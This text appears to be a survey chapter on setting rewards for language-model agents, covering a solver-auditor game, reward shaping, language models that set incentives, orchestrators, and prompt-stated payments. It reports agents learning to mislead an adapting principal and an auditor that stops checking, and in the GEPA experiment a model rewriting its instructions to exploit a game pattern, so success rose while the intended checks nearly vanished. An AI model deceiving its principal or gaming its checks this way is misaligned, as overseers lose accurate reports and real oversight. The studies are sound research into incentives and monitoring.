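Whether a trained agent would manipulate its principal depends on the period over which training counts its rewards. If the principal updates its policy only between episodes, an agent trained to maximise reward within one episode gains nothing by misleading it. If the principal adapts during the episode, misleading it can increase the agent's reward, and the agent can learn to do this through ordinary reinforcement learning without anyone programming it to deceive. Mu and colleagues' workers, for example, learned to make extra effort to seem more able.

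## Rewarding and directing language-model agents

A language model can be the agent in the two-level problem, trained on rewards that a principal chooses. It can also be the principal and choose incentives for other learners. In many recent systems, one language model assigns subtasks to others, as a manager does in feudal reinforcement learning, but it doesn't necessarily set their rewards.

### A solver and an auditor that keep learning

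Agarwal and colleagues tested their black-box method on two language models with partly opposed interests. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test to expose a bug or abstains. The principal values the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
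| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, auditor raises a false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

The models' training rewards are a separate set of numbers.

A simplified version of the game shows why choosing them is difficult. Suppose earlier training has left the solver with an extra gain Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer. It receives $r_A$ unless an audit exposes an error, in which case it receives $r_M$. The auditor earns c for catching an error, loses f for a false alarm, and pays a for every audit. If p is the probability of a good answer and q is the probability of an audit, both models are indifferent between their options when

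$$p = \frac{c-a}{c+f}, \qquad q = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

With c = 1, f = 0.5, a = 0.1, Ω = 0.5 and a gap of 2 between the solver's two rewards, the solver gives a good answer 60% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the gap to 4 halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves good answers at 60%, because fewer audits are enough when the penalty is harsher. Game theorists already knew this effect as the paradox of penalties. To get more good answers, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising c to 2 increases the rate of good answers to 76%.

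Learners may never settle at this equilibrium because it is generally not stable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the principal change the rewards during training. The principal has eight reward profiles, including one that encourages the solver to abstain and one that heavily penalises missed bugs. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a profile, trains the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and measures the average value of the results on new problems.

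The principal picks profiles by Thompson sampling, a bandit method. It draws a random score for each profile, centred on that profile's average result so far, and picks the profile with the highest score. Scores vary more for rarely tried profiles, so those profiles still sometimes get picked. Recent results count for more than old ones because the models keep changing.

Both models started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and trained on 3,609 problems. The comparisons used the same total number of training steps. The table shows wrong programs as a share of all responses to 200 held-out problems, with eight responses per problem.

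| Training rewards | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing profiles | 28.6% |
| Fixed default profile | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Under the fixed default profile, looking for bugs brought the auditor less reward as correct programs became more common, and by round 46 the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining, but the solver abstained selectively. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining was much less selective and skipped 97.5% of problems.

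On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, the solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer problems, and it abstained so often that its value to the principal fell below that of the untrained model. The principal had tuned its rewards to an easier mix of problems, and they did not suit LiveCodeBench.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the principal learned which rewards to use. The principal picked each profile between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, close to what random choice would produce. Its final estimates of the profiles' values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random part of each score had a standard deviation of at least 0.3. The benefit may therefore have come from varying the rewards rather than from learning which to use, and no comparison method switched between profiles at random.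 Each method was also trained only once.

Another test varied how often the principal changed the rewards while keeping the total amount of training roughly constant. Forty long rounds worked better than 80 shorter ones, and 160 even shorter rounds worked worse than 80. This fits the earlier evidence that a leader should let its followers adapt before it judges an incentive.

### Exaggerating the reward

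Developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, so it responds only partly to its reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward under this penalty as a Stackelberg game. If the original model gives response y with probability $\rho_0(y)$, the model that responds to reward r gives it with probability proportional to

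$$\rho_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where β is now the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the rational-inattention formula, with the original model's habits in place of the usual action.

Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values them at 1 and 2, respectively, and β is 1. If the principal uses these values as rewards, the probability of the neutral answer rises only to 23%. If the principal exaggerates the difference by setting rewards of 0 and 3, that probability rises to 69%, and the user's average value increases from 1.23 to 1.69.

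Rewards cannot be exaggerated without limit, because a model pushed too far can produce incoherent text that still scores well. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward at B. They prove that the best reward is then B for every response whose value to the user is above a cut-off and 0 for every response below it. The cut-off equals the average value the user ends up receiving, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

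Their experiments apply this reward while a fixed model generates text. A separate procedure uses the reward to change the probabilities of the model's possible next words. The reward can thus steer the model without changing its weights, but only because whoever runs the model controls its output.

### Language models as policymakers

A principal that learns by reinforcement learning may have to try hundreds of incentives, and the agents have to adapt to each one. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaces this principal with a language model that proposes incentives. The model's prompt contains a description of the game, a list of earlier proposals with their results, and a request for the next proposal. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents then train under the new incentives, and the system adds the result to the prompt. The language model's weights stay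 the same, so it learns only from the growing list, a process called in-context learning.

The researchers used three games. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if enough remain, and the principal sets a tax with three rates. In a larger version of Cleanup, it sets rewards for harvesting, cleaning and everything else. The third game is an Escape Room with five agents and three levers, only one of which works at a time. The table shows how many steps of testing each principal needed before its results levelled off, followed by its final payoff, averaged over ten runs.

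| Principal | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000; 46.4 | 90,000; 35.6 | 32; 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000; 44.4 | 89,000; 39.2 | 34; 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000; 44.7 | 2,465,000; 43.9 | 5,050; 23.5 |
| Simple bandit | 587,000; 44.0 | 2,003,000; 38.2 | 4,840; 24.0 |
| MetaGrad | Never; 16.5 | Never; 16.4 | Never; 2.5 |

GPT-4o mini needed about 27 times fewer steps than the AI Economist in Harvest and Cleanup, and about 160 times fewer in Escape Room. Based on the length of the tests, it needed about 12 proposals in Harvest, 30 in Cleanup and 6 in Escape Room.

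Part of this advantage came from what the language models had already learned. They did much worse when prompted to maximise an unnamed function instead of being given a description of the game. The other methods could not use such a description. The games also suited a principal that proposes a few fixed numbers. When Gasztowtt and colleagues removed all observations from the AI Economist in its original tax simulation and from MetaGrad in Escape Room, neither performed any worse, so the best incentives in those two environments did not need to vary with the situation.

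MetaGrad did well in Yang and colleagues' own Escape Room but failed here. The other principals let the agents adapt over many episodes before each test, but MetaGrad let them adapt over only one, because differentiating through a long series of updates takes too much computation and memory.

The language models sometimes got stuck making small changes to earlier proposals. In Cleanup, they tended not to set a very high reward for cleaning, although the principal benefited only from harvesting. Gemini settled on a cleaning reward of about 2.0, while the AI Economist reached 2.75 and got a higher final payoff.

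Both models are now old, and later systems have extended the idea. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to plan taxes and reports greater equality without a large loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) also replaces the reinforcement learners with simulated people, whose incomes and backgrounds follow US census statistics. It treats taxation as a Stackelberg game in which the planner and the simulated people both learn in context from numerical rewards. The models' weights don't change, so a tax can influence the simulated people only through the text they receive.

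### Orchestrators and their sub-agents

An orchestrator is a model that divides a task and delegates the parts to other models, its sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. The orchestrator decides when to create sub-agents and what each should do. It can direct up to 100 of them, according to the launch announcement on the Kimi website.

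The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, frozen while the orchestrator learns. The developers froze them because a correct final answer does not mean that every sub-agent did well, and because training all the agents together can be unstable. Freezing removes the non-stationarity that the sub-agents' learning would cause, whereas Ahilan and Dayan's method only reduced it.

The orchestrator's reward is

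$$\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, since it might otherwise learn to do everything alone. This reward could encourage it to create useless sub-agents, so the second term rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Unlike in a feudal hierarchy, the orchestrator receives the reward for a finished subtask. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training. The last term measures the quality of the final result.

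Training also limits the number of steps on the longest path through the task. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the longest path is 41 steps. Splitting the 40-step job into two 20-step jobs cuts the path to 21, while adding another short job makes no difference. The orchestrator therefore gains by dividing the work evenly, not just by using more sub-agents.

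On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts from the web, sub-agents raised the system's score from 72.7% to 79.0% and made it up to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts, the system scored 78.4%, compared with 74.9% for a single agent that managed its limited memory. These gains show that delegation helped, but not how the system would have done if the sub-agents had also been learning.

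Other orchestrators work similarly. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), a language model trained by reinforcement learning writes instructions for larger models. For each subtask, it chooses a worker and decides which earlier answers that worker can see. The workers are prompted but not trained. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator to choose from a fixed pool of models with different abilities, costs and tools. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to its orchestrator, which calls other agents the same way it calls tools. It rewards the orchestrator for correct answers, proper formatting, varied and parallel use of tools, and efficiency.

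*AOrchestra* (2026) describes a learnable orchestrator that creates each sub-agent by specifying its instructions, context, tools and underlying model. The orchestrator's objective subtracts a penalty for computing, time or money, which gives it an incentive to economise. The penalty is not a payment that a sub-agent could try to earn.

*SCOPE* (2025) comes closest to a feudal design. Its manager uses reinforcement learning to learn which subgoals to set for an "employee" program that has already learned to pursue them. The manager practises in a simulation that includes the employee, where it can see whether the employee reaches each subgoal in time. But the employee does not learn from the manager's choices at this stage, so the manager selects among existing skills and does not create new incentives.

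Some developers train a whole team of language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 papers and systems. Ten of them use a shared reward and so need no principal. Zhang also notes that public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe models delegating work to other models but don't specify whether reinforcement learning trained that coordination.

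None of the orchestrators described here sets rewards for its sub-agents to learn from. They assign goals as feudal managers do, but rely on the sub-agents' existing tendency to follow instructions. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lets sub-agents pause their work and ask the orchestrator for a change, but the orchestrator does not reward them for using this option well.

### Whether payment matters without training

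A frozen language model cannot update its weights in response to a reward, but it can respond to a reward in its prompt. In *PARL* (2025), a language model played simple games with its past moves and rewards listed in the prompt. In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross ice without falling into a hole, it averaged 0.66 with the true rewards and 0 with random ones. A model can therefore use rewards in its prompt to identify which actions worked.

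A promised payment has to influence an action before the model has any results to learn from. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game for two agents. One can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay k to look up a hidden danger that threatens its partner. The lookup brings the team a bonus of 1, of which the agent gets a share α. It benefits from looking only if

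$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

For example, at a cost of 0.1, it needs a share above 45%. The experiment fixed the partner's behaviour and varied α and k over 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often three models chose the lookup when it was slightly worse, equally good or slightly better for them.

| Model | Worse by 0.05 | Equal | Better by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
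| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Almost 100% |

These models switched almost as sharply as the perfectly rational agent in contract theory. However, the usual assumption about how agents break ties held for Opus but not for Nemotron.

Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Claude Fable 5 chose the lookup in 97.9% of decisions where it lost by doing so, although it correctly identified the better-paid option whenever Malenfant asked. Opus chose the lookup in 46.3% of such decisions. Since it did so in only 15% of cases just below the boundary, it must have chosen the lookup more often when the loss was larger, which a quantal response cannot explain. In their written reasoning, both models sometimes acknowledged the loss but prioritised protecting the partner.

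Fable was much more sensitive to cost when both agents were language models and had to complete the whole task. It chose the lookup 56% of the time at no cost, 6% at a cost of 0.15, and never at 0.40. A principal could not have predicted this from the first experiment. No model received any payoff in either experiment. The payoffs were only described in the instructions, so their effect depended on how earlier training had taught each model to treat such instructions.

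Rewards can also change a model's prompt instead of its weights. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its scores and rewrites its own instructions, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Rewarding the outcome raised the team's success rate from 22% to 100%, but the use of lookups, the checking that the game was meant to encourage, fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the dangerous option always had the highest listed value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

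A person or company that runs a language model can be paid in money. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to use, while the principal sees only the quality of the result. The principal offers the agent a share of the result's value, and the agent switches to a different model when that share exceeds a certain level. Sreenivas and Larson used performance data from mathematics and general-knowledge tests and had both sides learn with bandit algorithms, which settled close to the contract the theory predicts.
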